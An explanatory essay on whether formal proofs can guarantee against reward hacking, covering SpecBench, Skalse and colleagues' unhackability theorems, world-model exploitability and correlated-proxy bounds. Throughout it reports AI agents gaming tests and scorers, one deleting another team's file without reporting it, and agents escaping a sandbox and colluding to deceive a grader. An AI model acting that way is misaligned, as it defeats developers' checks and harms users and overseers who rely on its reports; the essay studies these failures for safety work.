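# What a formal guarantee against reward hacking could and could not promise

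## What reward hacking is and what a security proof consists of

Reward hacking happens when an AI system that learns from a score, or works towards one, scores well while doing badly at what its designers meant the score to measure. Many recent cases involve coding agents, which are language models that write, run and revise software with little supervision. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave such agents 30 programming jobs, each with a written specification and a suite of tests that the agent could run while it worked. One of the results was a 2,900-line "compiler". A compiler should translate any program in its language into a form that a machine can run, but this one was just a hash table (a structure for looking up stored entries) that passed the tests by recognising their inputs.

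Zhao and colleagues held back a second suite of tests to expose such cases. For a database program, the visible tests check joining tables and grouping rows one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine them in a single query. The specification already requires the combinations, so an honest program should pass both suites. Every frontier agent came close to a full score on the visible tests, and the agents' scores differed clearly only on the hidden ones. The largest gap between the two pass rates was 21 percentage points when the reference solution had fewer than 10,000 lines. Above 25,000 lines it reached 100 points, meaning that a program passed every visible test and failed every hidden one.

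Some of that gap is probably incompetence. Several agents built features that could not share data with one another, and weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones. But the definition of reward hacking does not depend on motive, and the outcome is the same for a developer who reads only the test report.

### Rewards, policies and returns

The visible test suite is a proxy reward, meaning the score actually used. The true reward measures what the designers want. It is usually not available in full during training, and in *SpecBench* the hidden tests stand in for it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) gives other examples of proxies: user ratings for helpful conversation, and benchmark scores for competence.

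A policy is the rule a system uses to choose its actions. It gives a probability to each possible action in each situation, and training searches for a policy that scores better. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) scores policies in the standard way. Each action earns a reward, a discount factor makes later rewards count for less, and the discounted sum over a whole run is the return. Chance affects both the policy and its surroundings, so a policy's score is its expected return, the average over all the ways a run could go.

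The same number comes out of a different calculation, which most of the theory prefers. Count how often, on average, the policy visits each combination of situation and action, with later visits discounted in the same way. These counts are the policy's occupancy measure. (Some authors rescale them to add up to one.) The expected return is then a weighted sum, with the rewards as weights:

J(π) = Σ R(s, a) × F(s, a)

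Here π is the policy, R(s, a) is the reward for action a in situation s, and F(s, a) is the discounted number of visits to that pair.

Suppose an agent repeatedly faces the same situation, a failing test, and has two actions. It can repair the program, or it can special-case the test by adding code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Each step counts for 0.9 as much as the step before, so the weights of all the steps add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ... = 10. A repair works nine times out of ten, so it earns 0.9 on average under both the proxy reward and the true reward. A special case always passes the test but is worth nothing to the user, so it earns 1 under the proxy reward and 0 under the true one.

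| Policy | Repair visits | Special-case visits | Proxy return | True return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always repair | 10 | 0 | 9.0 | 9.0 |
| Special-case one time in five | 8 | 2 | 9.2 | 7.2 |
| Always special-case | 0 | 10 | 10.0 | 0 |

Training on the proxy moves the agent down the table. In each row, the proxy and true returns are calculated from the same visit counts but with different weights. Much of the mathematics depends on this, including the result on when a higher proxy return can never come with a lower true return.

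### What a measured rate gives

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026 by the AI security company Gray Swan, shows how common reward hacking is. It gives the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios built around ordinary tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the rates at the other end of the ranking, 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Cheating here includes tampering with the scorer and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. One agent, assigned to free space in a shared build cache, deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and filed no report.

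Such a figure is a rate on chosen tasks, and it carries sampling error. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated in 4.1% of runs, with a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. A model that cheats in none of 125 independent runs could still have an underlying rate as high as about 2.4%, at 95% confidence. Detection adds further error. In its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) used a language model to look for cheating in the records of test runs, and it treats its counts as lower bounds because the monitor may miss some cheating.

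The larger difficulty is that the rate of reward hacking changes with the tasks. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that models with almost no exploits on standard tasks had higher rates on harder variants of them. The rate also depends on whether neighbouring agents cheat. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, placed agents in networks of 256, where 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Zhao and colleagues measured less hacking in more capable models, but Rogero cites two other studies that found mostly the reverse, so there is no dependable trend to extrapolate from.

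A proof would add a statement about every case in its scope. *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, a lecture at MIT (Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan, 2026), illustrates the difference with a medical example: a model may be 99% accurate on benchmarks, but a patient still wants to know whether the diagnosis drawn from one particular file is correct. Gray Swan ran the real models on a few tasks, whereas a theorem covers every case of a mathematical model, but somebody then has to establish that the real system resembles that model.

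### How a security proof works

For about four decades, cryptographers have usually proved a scheme secure by showing that anyone who could break it could also solve a mathematical problem that experts believe to be hard. Few proofs show outright that a scheme is unbreakable. The argument that turns a break of the scheme into a solution of the problem is called a reduction.

Michael Rabin's 1979 encryption scheme has a reduction short enough to follow by hand. The public key is a number n, the product of two secret primes. To encrypt a message x, the sender squares it, divides by n and sends the remainder. Reading the message requires finding a square root in this arithmetic of remainders, which is easy for the key's owner, who knows the primes. In real use n has hundreds of digits, but this example uses 77.

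Anyone with a method for finding such roots without the primes could use it to factor 77. They pick a number at random, say 9, whose square, 81, leaves the remainder 4 when divided by 77. They then apply the method to 4. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave the remainder 4, namely 2, 9, 68 and 75. The method receives only the 4, so its answer can't depend on which of these numbers was picked, and half the time it returns 2 or 75. If it returns 2, then 77 must divide 9² − 2², which equals (9 − 2) × (9 + 2), or 7 × 11, and 7 and 11 are the factors. If it returns 9 or 68, they try again with another random number. On average, two attempts are enough.

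So any method for reading messages encrypted with Rabin's scheme is also a method for factoring, and mathematicians have long searched for a fast way to factor large numbers. This is the only evidence for the scheme's security. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan call this "win-win", since either the scheme is secure or somebody has made a mathematical discovery, though that discovery could expose users' messages.

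The same proof also provides an attack. If an intruder can get the owner of the key to decrypt messages the intruder chooses and reveal the results, the intruder can use the owner as the root-finder, factor n and read every encrypted message. The proof is still correct, but it covers only an attacker who sees just the public key and the encrypted messages.

Koblitz and Menezes (2019) divide a security proof into four parts in *Critical Perspectives on Provable Security*, a review of fifteen years of their own critical papers. The first part is a precise description of the protocol, including the choice of parameters and any checks along the way. The second is a set of definitions that fix the adversary's goal, its means of interacting with the system and its computing power. A typical goal is to tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, in a given time and with a success rate better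 than a coin toss by a given margin. The third part is a set of explicit assumptions, such as the hardness of factoring. The fourth is the proof itself, which shows that if an adversary could reach the goal, one of the assumptions would be false. Koblitz and Menezes add a fifth step, interpretation, in which someone tells the practitioner what the theorem guarantees without overstating it.

Each part can fail even if the others hold. The protocol description may assume that incoming values have the proper form when nobody checks them. The definitions may omit something that real attackers do, such as timing a device while it computes (a side-channel attack). An assumption may have little evidence behind it. The proof may contain an error, or it may be correct but give a bound too weak to guarantee anything at the key sizes people use. Koblitz and Menezes still think proofs are worth having,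 partly because a proof rules out whole classes of attack, so testers can concentrate on the remaining ones and on the assumptions.

### The questions to ask of a training guarantee

Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan propose applying the recipe to machine learning: define the task, model the adversary, define what a trustworthy solution is, and prove that a solution is trustworthy if an assumption holds. Anyone judging such a guarantee can turn each part into a question. A small theorem about the two-action agent makes these questions concrete: every policy that special-cases at most one time in twenty has a true return of at least 8.55.

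- What is the promise? It is a floor under the true return. Hacking remains possible, since a policy can special-case one time in twenty, raise its proxy return from 9 to 9.05 and stay within the theorem.
- Which system does the theorem cover? It covers an agent with one situation and two actions. A real coding agent might also edit the test file, an action for which the model has no entry.
- What does the promise hold against? It holds against any policy under the limit, however training arrived there. It gives no protection from a model that keeps to the limit only while someone is counting.
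- On which assumptions does it rest? Honest repairs must work nine times in ten, and the limit must hold. To enforce the limit, somebody has to detect special-casing, and a reliable detector would already be most of a cure.
- What are the numbers? With a limit of one in twenty, the floor is 8.55 out of a possible 9. With a limit of one in two it is 4.5, and the theorem is just as true.
- Is the proof right? Here it takes one line, because the true return is 9 times the share of honest repairs. For a theorem about a realistic training method the proof may run to dozens of pages, and the code that carries out the training has to match it.

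The answers to the first and third questions are in what Koblitz and Menezes call the definitions, and readers of a theorem easily confuse the two answers. The promise "The agent will not hack its reward" includes neither.

### Who searches for the flaw

The adversaries in a cryptographic security proof represent what Koblitz and Menezes call "malicious human opponents who are clever, devious, and powerful". In a training guarantee, the training process or the model it produces searches for the flaw, and this difference affects all of the questions above.

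Skalse and colleagues treat the training process as a search that yields one candidate policy after another and tends towards higher proxy reward. They cautiously assume nothing about the path the search takes, arguing that researchers poorly understand how large learning systems are optimised. The search involves no malice or knowledge of the theorem, but it can find a flaw by accident. Rogero points out that when a hack succeeds during training, it raises the score, so training strengthens the tendency to repeat it.

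The trained model may search more deliberately. In 72% of the reward-hacking episodes in Thaman's benchmark, the model's written reasoning contained an explicit rationale for the exploit. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test broke out of their closed environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the test. According to Faisal, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board while they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. A definition of the adversary limited to the test environment would have left all of this out.

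Developers have one advantage over cryptographers, who cannot control how long or where a codebreaker searches. A developer can end training after a fixed number of steps, or penalise a policy for moving far from a trusted one, and a theorem can assume these limits. But such a theorem covers only the training run, and a finished model that reasons about its grader can keep looking for flaws once deployed.

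## Guarantees that a higher proxy reward never means a worse outcome

If a developer could prove that no policy with a higher proxy return has a lower true return, training could raise the proxy score by any route without leaving users worse off. Skalse and colleagues studied when this guarantee can hold, and their main theorem rules it out for nearly every policy set that a learning system searches in practice.

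Their definition compares policies two at a time. Two reward functions are hackable, relative to an environment and a policy set, if the set contains policies π and π′ with

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

where J₁ and J₂ are the expected returns under the two rewards. If there is no such pair, the rewards are unhackable. Either reward can serve as the proxy, since swapping π and π′ swaps their roles. A tie under one of the rewards does not count as a reversal, so even with an unhackable proxy the true return can fall while the proxy return stays level.

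Two kinds of unhackable pairs are of little use. A reward is trivial on a policy set if it gives every policy the same return, and a trivial proxy cannot contradict the true reward because it ranks no policy above another. Two rewards are equivalent on a policy set if they rank its policies in the same order, but a designer who could write down an equivalent proxy would already have captured the true reward. Skalse and colleagues asked whether any other unhackable pairs exist.

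The definition does not refer to the learning algorithm. A single reversed pair of policies makes two rewards hackable, however unlikely training is to move from one policy to the other. Counting only sequences of policies with steadily rising proxy return would change nothing, because a reversed pair is already such a sequence. Skalse and colleagues were this cautious because learning systems often settle on mediocre policies and then improve abruptly. For example, an agent controlling Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot, started cartwheeling and did so well that it broke the simulator. A guarantee that relied on training following a predictable path would fail when the policy changed this abruptly.

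### A robot with three rooms to clean

The paper's example is a household robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A plan specifies which rooms to clean, so there are eight plans, and a reward is a list of three numbers, one per room. The true reward is [1, 1, 1], but suppose the designer leaves out the kitchen and uses the proxy [1, 1, 0]. One plan scores higher than another under this proxy only if it cleans more rooms out of the attic and bedroom. That adds at least 1 to the true return, and skipping the kitchen loses at most 1, so the true return cannot fall and the proxy is unhackable over the eight plans.

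The proxy [1, 0, 0], which leaves out the bedroom as well, is hackable. Cleaning only the attic earns 1 under this proxy and cleaning the other two rooms earns 0, but the true returns are 1 and 2. Rounding off the rooms' values can also make a proxy hackable. With a true reward of [1, 1.5, 2], the proxy [1, 1, 1] is unhackable. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the same proxy ranks the attic and bedroom together (true return 2.5) above the kitchen alone (true return 3). Skalse and colleagues found no simple rule for what a designer may safely omit, so somebody has to check that the proxy and the true reward never rank two sets of rooms in opposite orders.

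All this assumes that the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Most learning systems choose actions probabilistically, so suppose the robot can also follow a policy that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time.

| Policy | True return | Return under [1, 1, 0] | Return under [1, 0, 0] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attic only | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Bedroom and kitchen | 2 | 1 | 0 |
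| Kitchen always, attic half the time | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Switching from the mixed policy to cleaning only the attic raises the return under [1, 1, 0] from 0.5 to 1 but lowers the true return from 1.5 to 1. The proxy is now hackable, although neither reward has changed. The earlier argument relied on every proxy gain being worth at least one whole room, but the robot can now stop cleaning the kitchen for a proxy gain of less than one room. If it had cleaned the attic 99 times in 100, the same switch would raise the proxy return by 0.01 and lower the true return by 0.99.

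### Why almost every proxy is hackable

The robot example is typical, as shown by the impossibility theorem that Skalse and colleagues proved for every environment with finitely many situations and actions. The theorem applies to any policy set that contains an open set, meaning that it includes some policy and every policy with close enough action probabilities. If two non-trivial rewards are unhackable on such a set, they must be equivalent, meaning that they rank all the policies the same way.

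The proof relies on a policy's return being a weighted sum of its visit counts. For the robot, three numbers can serve as the visit counts: the probabilities a, b and k of cleaning the attic, the bedroom and the kitchen. Each policy is then a point in a cube, with a true return of a + b + k and a return under [1, 1, 0] of a + b. At the centre of the cube, all three probabilities are 0.5. The points with the same true return as the centre form a plane, and the points with the same proxy return form a different plane. The two planes cross at the centre, and between them lies a wedge where the proxy return is higher than at the centre and the true return is lower. For example, raising a by 0.01 and lowering k by 0.02 raises the proxy return by 0.01 and lowers the true return by 0.01. Because the wedge begins at the centre, even a tiny neighbourhood of policies around the centre contains part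 of it.

In general, the points are lists of visit counts with many more coordinates. Skalse and colleagues first show that an open set of policies corresponds to an open set of visit counts, so a small enough step in any direction still lands on the counts of some policy. If two rewards are unhackable, there can be no wedge, so their planes must coincide. Policies near that point that tie under one reward therefore also tie under the other. Because returns are linear, the planes for all other levels of return are parallel to these, and the agreement about ties extends to the whole policy set. Unhackability rules out opposite orders for policies that do not tie, so the two rewards rank all the policies the same way.

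The result would be false without linearity. In a later blog post, *Defining and Characterising Reward Hacking*, Skalse compares two functions of a single number. One always increases, along an S-shaped curve, and the other is zero for negative numbers and increases from there. The second ignores differences among negative numbers but never reverses the first's ordering. Designers would like a proxy that ignores some differences and gets the rest right, but linearity rules this out on large policy sets.

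Ignoring policies that a competent learner would never produce does not help either. The set of all policies within some margin of the best one still contains an open set, and so does the set of nearly deterministic policies, which take one favoured action in each situation with at least a given probability. According to Skalse's post, the same is true of the policies sufficiently close to a base policy. Training that stays near a trusted starting point may have a different guarantee, but it cannot have this one unless the proxy is equivalent to the true reward on the policies near that point.

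Equivalence leaves a designer little freedom, because an equivalent proxy cannot leave out anything that matters. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) restates a result that two rewards rank all policies alike only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is multiplication by a positive number. The second, potential shaping, adds reward when the agent enters a situation and subtracts it when the agent leaves, so that over a whole run these amounts cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting situation. The third moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the action's average reward the same.

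Statements of the theorem sometimes omit the case where the two rewards are equivalent. According to the abstract of the 2022 paper, two rewards can be unhackable over all stochastic policies only if one of them is constant. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) also omits the policy set and concludes that exploits exist for any non-trivial proxy. But a proxy equal to twice the true reward is non-trivial and has no exploits.

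Given a proof that a non-trivial proxy is unhackable, a reader can therefore ask whether the proxy is the true reward in another form and, if not, which policies the proof leaves out. Skalse and colleagues conclude that, to prevent reward hacking, developers have to limit the set of policies, limit optimisation, or stop optimising a reward altogether. They recommend using a learned reward to find a policy, then validating that policy before deploying it.

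### Finite policy sets and a missing condition

The theorem does not apply to the robot's eight yes-or-no plans because a finite set of plans contains no open set. Skalse and colleagues also showed that for any true reward, and any finite set with at least two policies that differ in their visit counts, some non-trivial proxy is unhackable without being equivalent to the true reward. One way to find such a proxy is to change the true reward gradually into its negative. Some ranking must reverse along the way, and the two policies tie at the moment of reversal, so the reward at the first such tie is the proxy. For example, if the true reward is [1, 1.5, 2], lowering the kitchen's value to 1.5 ties it with the bedroom, and [1, 1.5, 1.5] is an unhackable proxy. If the kitchen's value drops to 1.4, the proxy ranks the bedroom above the kitchen and is hackable.

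This shows only that a suitable proxy exists. To find it, a designer needs the true reward and a list of the policies that training can reach, and usually has neither. The list is long even for a small problem. An agent with 20 situations and two actions in each has about a million deterministic policies, which form some 550 billion pairs.

Because computers store numbers with limited precision, the policies of any real neural network form a finite set. But this set is so dense that the first tie would probably appear after a minute change to the true reward, and the resulting proxy would have to capture almost everything the true reward does. Skalse's post similarly explains that the theorem works by perturbing the true reward slightly and is "unlikely to be very helpful in practice".

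The finite-set theorem also needs a condition that the 2022 paper left out. Bhamidipaty, Whitammer and colleagues (2026), in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*, showed that the theorem fails when the visit counts of all the policies lie on a single line. For example, for the coding agent that can either repair a program or special-case its test, the policies "always repair", "special-case one time in five" and "always special-case" have visit counts of (10, 0), (8, 2) and (0, 10), which lie on a line. How a reward ranks these policies depends only on whether it gives more for a repair or for a special case. If it gives more for a repair, the ranking matches that of the true reward. If it gives more for a special case, the ranking is reversed, and if it gives the same for both, all three policies tie. Every non-trivial, unhackable proxy is therefore equivalent to the true reward. Any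 set of two policies has the same problem.

The original proof miscounts dimensions. The gradual change from a reward to its negative has to avoid trivial rewards, and the proof treats these as too small a set to block every path. A trivial reward only has to give every policy the same return, but the proof's count is right only if that return must be zero. Allowing any shared return adds one dimension, and when the visit counts lie on a line, every path must cross the set of trivial rewards. A corollary in the 2022 paper has a similar error. According to the corollary, whenever the true reward ranks two or more policies without ties, there is a non-trivial proxy that differs only by turning some of those rankings into ties. With exactly two policies there is only one ranking, and turning it into a tie leaves a trivial reward.

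Bhamidipaty and colleagues' correction came four years after the original paper, and they call it minor. Three policies that do not lie on a line are enough to restore the theorem, and the correction does not affect the impossibility result for larger sets.

### Learned world models

Their paper is mainly about a related problem, which arises when agents practise inside a world model, a learned program that predicts what each action will lead to. The reward may be exactly right while the predictions are wrong. A world model is exploitable if, for some pair of policies, one has the strictly higher return according to the model and the other has the strictly higher return in the real environment. Bhamidipaty and colleagues note that this can also describe agents that score well in training but pursue something else after deployment, if one treats the training environment as an imperfect model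 of the world outside.

The argument with planes does not carry over to this problem. Two rewards put different weights on the same visit counts, but two world models give the same policy different visit counts, so the two planes cannot be drawn in a common space. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compare slopes instead. At each policy, they find the direction of change that raises the return fastest under the world model and the direction that raises it fastest in the real environment. If the two directions differ anywhere in an open set of policies, some small change raises one return and lowers the other. If they agree throughout the open set, the model and the environment must rank all policies alike, and most of the proof is devoted to showing this.

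The conclusion for world models matches the one for rewards. If a policy set contains an open set and the policies do not all tie in the real environment, a non-trivial world model is exploitable unless it ranks the policies exactly as the real environment does. The same argument covers pairs of rewards, so it provides a second proof of the 2022 theorem, though both proofs use the same lemma about visit counts.

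The parallel fails for finite sets of policies, even with the corrected condition. Bhamidipaty and colleagues give a counterexample with two situations, in each of which one action earns 1 and the other earns 0. One policy always takes the rewarded action, another never does, and a third takes it in only one situation. Whatever the actions lead to, the third policy's return falls strictly between the other two. Every world model therefore ranks the three policies in the same order, so any unexploitable model is also equivalent. Planning is safe here because prediction errors can't change the ranking, but the counterexample disproves the general theorem that a useful approximation always exists for finite sets. Bhamidipaty and colleagues doubt that any simple condition would guarantee safety on such sets.

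They therefore relax the definition. A world model is ε-exploitable if, for some pair of policies, the model puts one ahead by more than ε and the real environment puts the other ahead by more than ε. This weaker standard does allow a guarantee, which depends on how far ahead the agent plans. The effective horizon is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor, so a factor of 0.9 gives a horizon of 10 steps. Let every reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the largest error the model makes, in any situation and for any action, about the probability of what happens next. No pair of policies is ε-exploitable as long as the effective horizon is at most

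H(ε, δ) = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

With a prediction error of 1% and a tolerance ε of 1, the safe horizon is 11 steps. To plan 100 steps ahead with the same tolerance, the agent needs a model with an error of about 0.01%. If the error stays at 1% and the horizon is 100 steps, the theorem rules out only reversals larger than 49.75, on a scale where the highest possible return is 100.

A tighter proof would not change that figure, as an example shows. An agent earns 1 point per step until it falls into a pit it cannot leave. One action is safe and the other carries a 1% risk of falling, but the world model swaps the two. In the model, the risky action is worth 100 and the safe one 50.25, when the true values are the reverse.

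The relaxed definition counts a reversed pair only when both gaps exceed ε, so a model that puts the wrong policy ahead by less than ε passes, however much worse that policy really is. Applied to rewards with a tolerance of 0.01 or more, the same standard would permit the case of the robot that lost 0.99 of true return for a proxy gain of 0.01. Within the safe horizon, however, the inequalities in the proof keep the real loss below 2ε, so a developer who can tolerate a loss of 1 point should set ε to 0.5. Skalse and colleagues had suggested a different relaxation for rewards that would count a reversed pair whenever the true returns differ by more than ε, which would include the robot's case.

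### Is the definition too strict?

A proxy is hackable if it and the true reward rank just one pair of policies in opposite orders, even if training never comes near those policies. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) call unhackability "clearly too restrictive" and require only that the proxy correlate with the true reward on a trusted policy's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues themselves describe their definition as "arguably too strict" and add that a hackable proxy is far from certain to lead to hacking.

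They are most uneasy about the symmetry of their definition. A policy with a low proxy return and a high true return can make a proxy hackable, yet it does no harm if training never finds it. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. Simple policies of this kind worry them more, because one could appear early in training and lead developers to trust the proxy before further training replaced it with a worse policy. They suggest weighting each pair of policies that the two rewards rank in opposite order by the chance that training encounters it. This would require assumptions about how training searches for policies, which their definition avoids.

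Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) point out in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* that a proxy's hackability also doesn't determine whether the resulting policy does good or harm. They judge a policy against what would happen if nobody deployed an agent. By that standard, the hackable proxy [1, 0, 0] does some good, because a robot trained on it at least cleans the attic, while a robot trained on the unhackable proxy [0, 0, 0] may clean nothing.

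*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) makes the point about unreached policies precise for policy gradient, the usual method for training language models on a reward. The paper studies a simplified setting with one prompt, a simple kind of model and exact calculations in place of sampling. If the proxy is wrong only about outputs that the starting model rarely produces, training on it gives nearly the same policy as training on the true reward. The paper also proves that some errors help. Training can stall on a mediocre output that the starting model already favours, and a proxy that scores this output too low prevents that. Such a proxy is generally hackable over the set of all policies, but training on it can raise the true reward faster than training on the true reward would.

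However, "rarely" is a strict requirement here, because the starting probability that the theorem permits for wrongly scored outputs shrinks exponentially with the length of training. Suppose reward errors are at most 1, features (the numbers that describe each output to the model) are scaled to length 1, and the tolerated difference between the two policies is 1%. One unit of training time then allows a starting probability of about one in a million, and two units allow about four in a hundred billion. The condition is sufficient and may well be stricter than necessary, but a developer relying on it would need evidence that it holds. To confirm the one-in-a-million figure at 95% confidence by sampling, they would have to draw more than three million outputs for a single prompt and find none that were wrongly scored.

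## Guarantees for policies kept close to a trusted one

A developer who cannot get a proxy that ranks all policies correctly might settle for a trained policy that does no worse than a base policy the developer already trusts. Laidlaw and colleagues use this comparison to define reward hacking, which in their sense happens when a policy optimised for the proxy has a lower true return than the base policy.

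A reward is defined as an r-correlated proxy if its correlation with the true reward is a positive number r. The correlation is calculated over the situation-action pairs that the base policy visits, weighted by how often it visits them. The two rewards can differ by any amount on pairs the base policy never visits. The definition excludes rewards that aren't plausible proxies, such as the true reward multiplied by −1. Training on that reward would ruin the true return, but few people would call the result reward hacking.

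One test case is a simulated motorway junction where a few self-driving cars mix with human drivers. The true reward is a short average commute, and the proxy is the average speed of all cars. In ordinary driving, higher average speeds go with shorter commutes. But a policy trained only on average speed parks a car on the slip road and leaves it there. Motorway traffic no longer slows for merging cars, so the average speed rises, while the drivers stuck on the slip road never arrive. Human drivers hardly ever do this, so it barely affected the correlation that made speed look like a good proxy.

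### A floor under the true return

Let P be the trained policy's gain in proxy return over the base policy, and T its gain in true return. Each is an average per step, divided by the standard deviation of that reward on the base policy's behaviour. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

T ≥ (1/r) × (P − √((1 − r²) × χ²))

for any policy that visits only pairs of situation and action that the base policy also visits. The symbol χ² (chi-squared) stands for a distance between the two occupancy measures, rescaled here to add up to one. For each pair, take the difference between the two policies' shares of visits, square it and divide by the base policy's share, then add up the results. If the base policy spends 1% of its time on something and the trained policy spends 11%, that item alone contributes 0.1² / 0.01 = 1.

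The proof splits the proxy into a useful part and a remainder. First rescale both rewards so that, on the base policy's behaviour, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The proxy then equals r times the true reward plus a remainder that is uncorrelated with the true reward and has a variance of 1 − r². Averaging over the trained policy's visits gives

P = rT + E

where E is the average remainder. Training can raise P by raising T, which is what the developer wants, or by raising E, which does the user no good.

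The last step is to bound E. The remainder averages zero under the base policy, so E comes entirely from changes in the shares of visits. It equals the sum, over all pairs, of the remainder times the change in share. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, this sum is at most √(1 − r²) · √χ², where the first factor measures the size of the remainder and the second the size of the changes. Substituting this maximum for E in T = (P − E)/r gives the theorem.

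Suppose that χ² is 1 and the proxy gain is 0.8. With r = 0.8, the penalty is √0.36 = 0.6, and the true gain is at least (0.8 − 0.6)/0.8 = 0.25 standard deviations. With r = 0.5, the penalty is 0.87 and the lower bound on the true gain is −0.13, so the theorem no longer rules out a loss.

A proxy gain of 0.8 is already large in this example. By the same inequality, P cannot exceed √χ², so no policy at this distance could gain more than 1. The floor is above zero only if the policy achieves more than a fraction √(1 − r²) of that maximum, which is 60% for r = 0.8, 87% for r = 0.5 and 95% for r = 0.3. With a weakly correlated proxy, improvement is therefore guaranteed only when training has raised the proxy nearly as much as the distance allows.

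### Distance in visits and distance in actions

Developers who train language models on human feedback already penalise distance from a base model, usually measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence. This is the average logarithm of the ratio between the trained model's probability for an action and the base model's. Laidlaw and colleagues recommend replacing KL with χ² and comparing how often the policies visit each situation and action, instead of comparing their choices within each situation.

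They prove that the second change is necessary for a guarantee of this kind. For any measure of distance between choices in a broad family that includes KL and χ², there is an environment in which some policy scores better than the base policy on the penalised proxy and worse on the true reward. In the proof, part of the environment has a good situation that the agent can leave but never re-enter. With a discount factor of 0.99, a base policy that leaves it with a probability of 1% per step spends half its discounted time there, while a policy that leaves with a probability of 2% per step spends only a third. Over a longer horizon, a smaller change in choices has the same effect, so a penalty on choices can become negligible while the harm does not.

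The two kinds of distance are the same for a chatbot that receives one prompt and gives one reply, because the reply is its only action. Agents that use tools over many steps don't have this protection.

### Tests in traffic, epidemics, diabetes and chat

Laidlaw and colleagues tested the penalties in four realistic settings and a small grid world. In the traffic simulator, the base policy imitated a standard model of human driving. In a model of the COVID-19 pandemic, the policy sets the level of lockdown and the proxy omits the political consequences. The base policy there imitated a mix of hand-written and real government strategies. In a simulator of patients with type 1 diabetes, the policy doses insulin and the proxy puts the cost of the insulin ahead of the patient's health. Its base policy imitated a conventional insulin controller. In the human-feedback setting, they trained a 1.4-billion-parameter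 language model on scores from a 70-million-parameter reward model, and used an 8-billion-parameter reward model as a stand-in for the true reward.

The table gives the median true reward over five runs. Higher is better, so the best negative value is the one closest to zero.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Human feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 |
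| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 |
| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 |
| χ² on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 |
| KL on visits | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as on actions |
| χ² on visits | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as on actions |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not run |

Without a penalty, every policy hacked its reward. In the glucose setting, most of the improvement came from measuring distance from the trusted policy by visits to situations and actions, and the choice between χ² and KL mattered much less. In the pandemic setting, a variant that counted only visits to situations did better still, and there KL (−10.24) beat χ² (−10.68). The human-feedback setting has no run trained on the true reward because the 8-billion-parameter model that supplies that reward could itself be hacked with enough training.

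These figures each use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward, which a developer without access to that reward could not have picked. In the glucose setting, the best strength for the χ² penalty on visits was 0.01, while strengths of 0.0025 and 0.05 gave −93.3 and −113.3, both well below the base policy.

The second of those failures is surprising because the penalty was as strong as the theorem could require. The theorem applies to maximising the proxy return minus λ√χ², where λ is the proxy's standard deviation times √(1 − r²). The standard deviation was 0.05, so λ = 0.05 is enough for any positive r. The base policy has a penalised gain of zero, so the best policy's gain is at least zero, and by the theorem its true return is at least the base policy's. The actual run ended far lower, so it must have departed from the mathematics somewhere, most likely in the optimisation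 or the estimate of the distance.

Separate evidence suggests that the χ² estimate may be unreliable. Nobody can list the visit counts of a large system, so Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network, a discriminator, to tell the two policies' behaviour apart, and computed χ² from its outputs. In a check on the glucose simulator, its outputs were close to the exact values. But Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, found that the original code gave the discriminator too few updates. In the traffic setting, its loss stayed near 1.4. A network that always assigns the two policies equal probability has a loss of 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, and would give an estimated distance of zero. With more training, Liu and colleagues brought the loss below 0.2.

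### What the floor is relative to

The theorem compares a policy only with the base policy, so any cheating in the base policy becomes part of the standard. Suppose the coding agent's base policy special-cases one test in five. Nine in ten of its repairs work, so its true return is 7.2, out of the 10 it would earn by repairing every program. The correlation between the two rewards on its behaviour is about 0.47, so the proxy still qualifies. If training then teaches the agent to make repairs that always work, but also to special-case one test in four, its true return rises to 7.5. The agent now cheats more, but the definition does not count this as reward hacking because the true return has risen.

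The return is also an average over everything the policy does. An agent that does slightly better on 99 projects and destroys the hundredth can stay above the floor, provided the loss is not enormous under the true reward.

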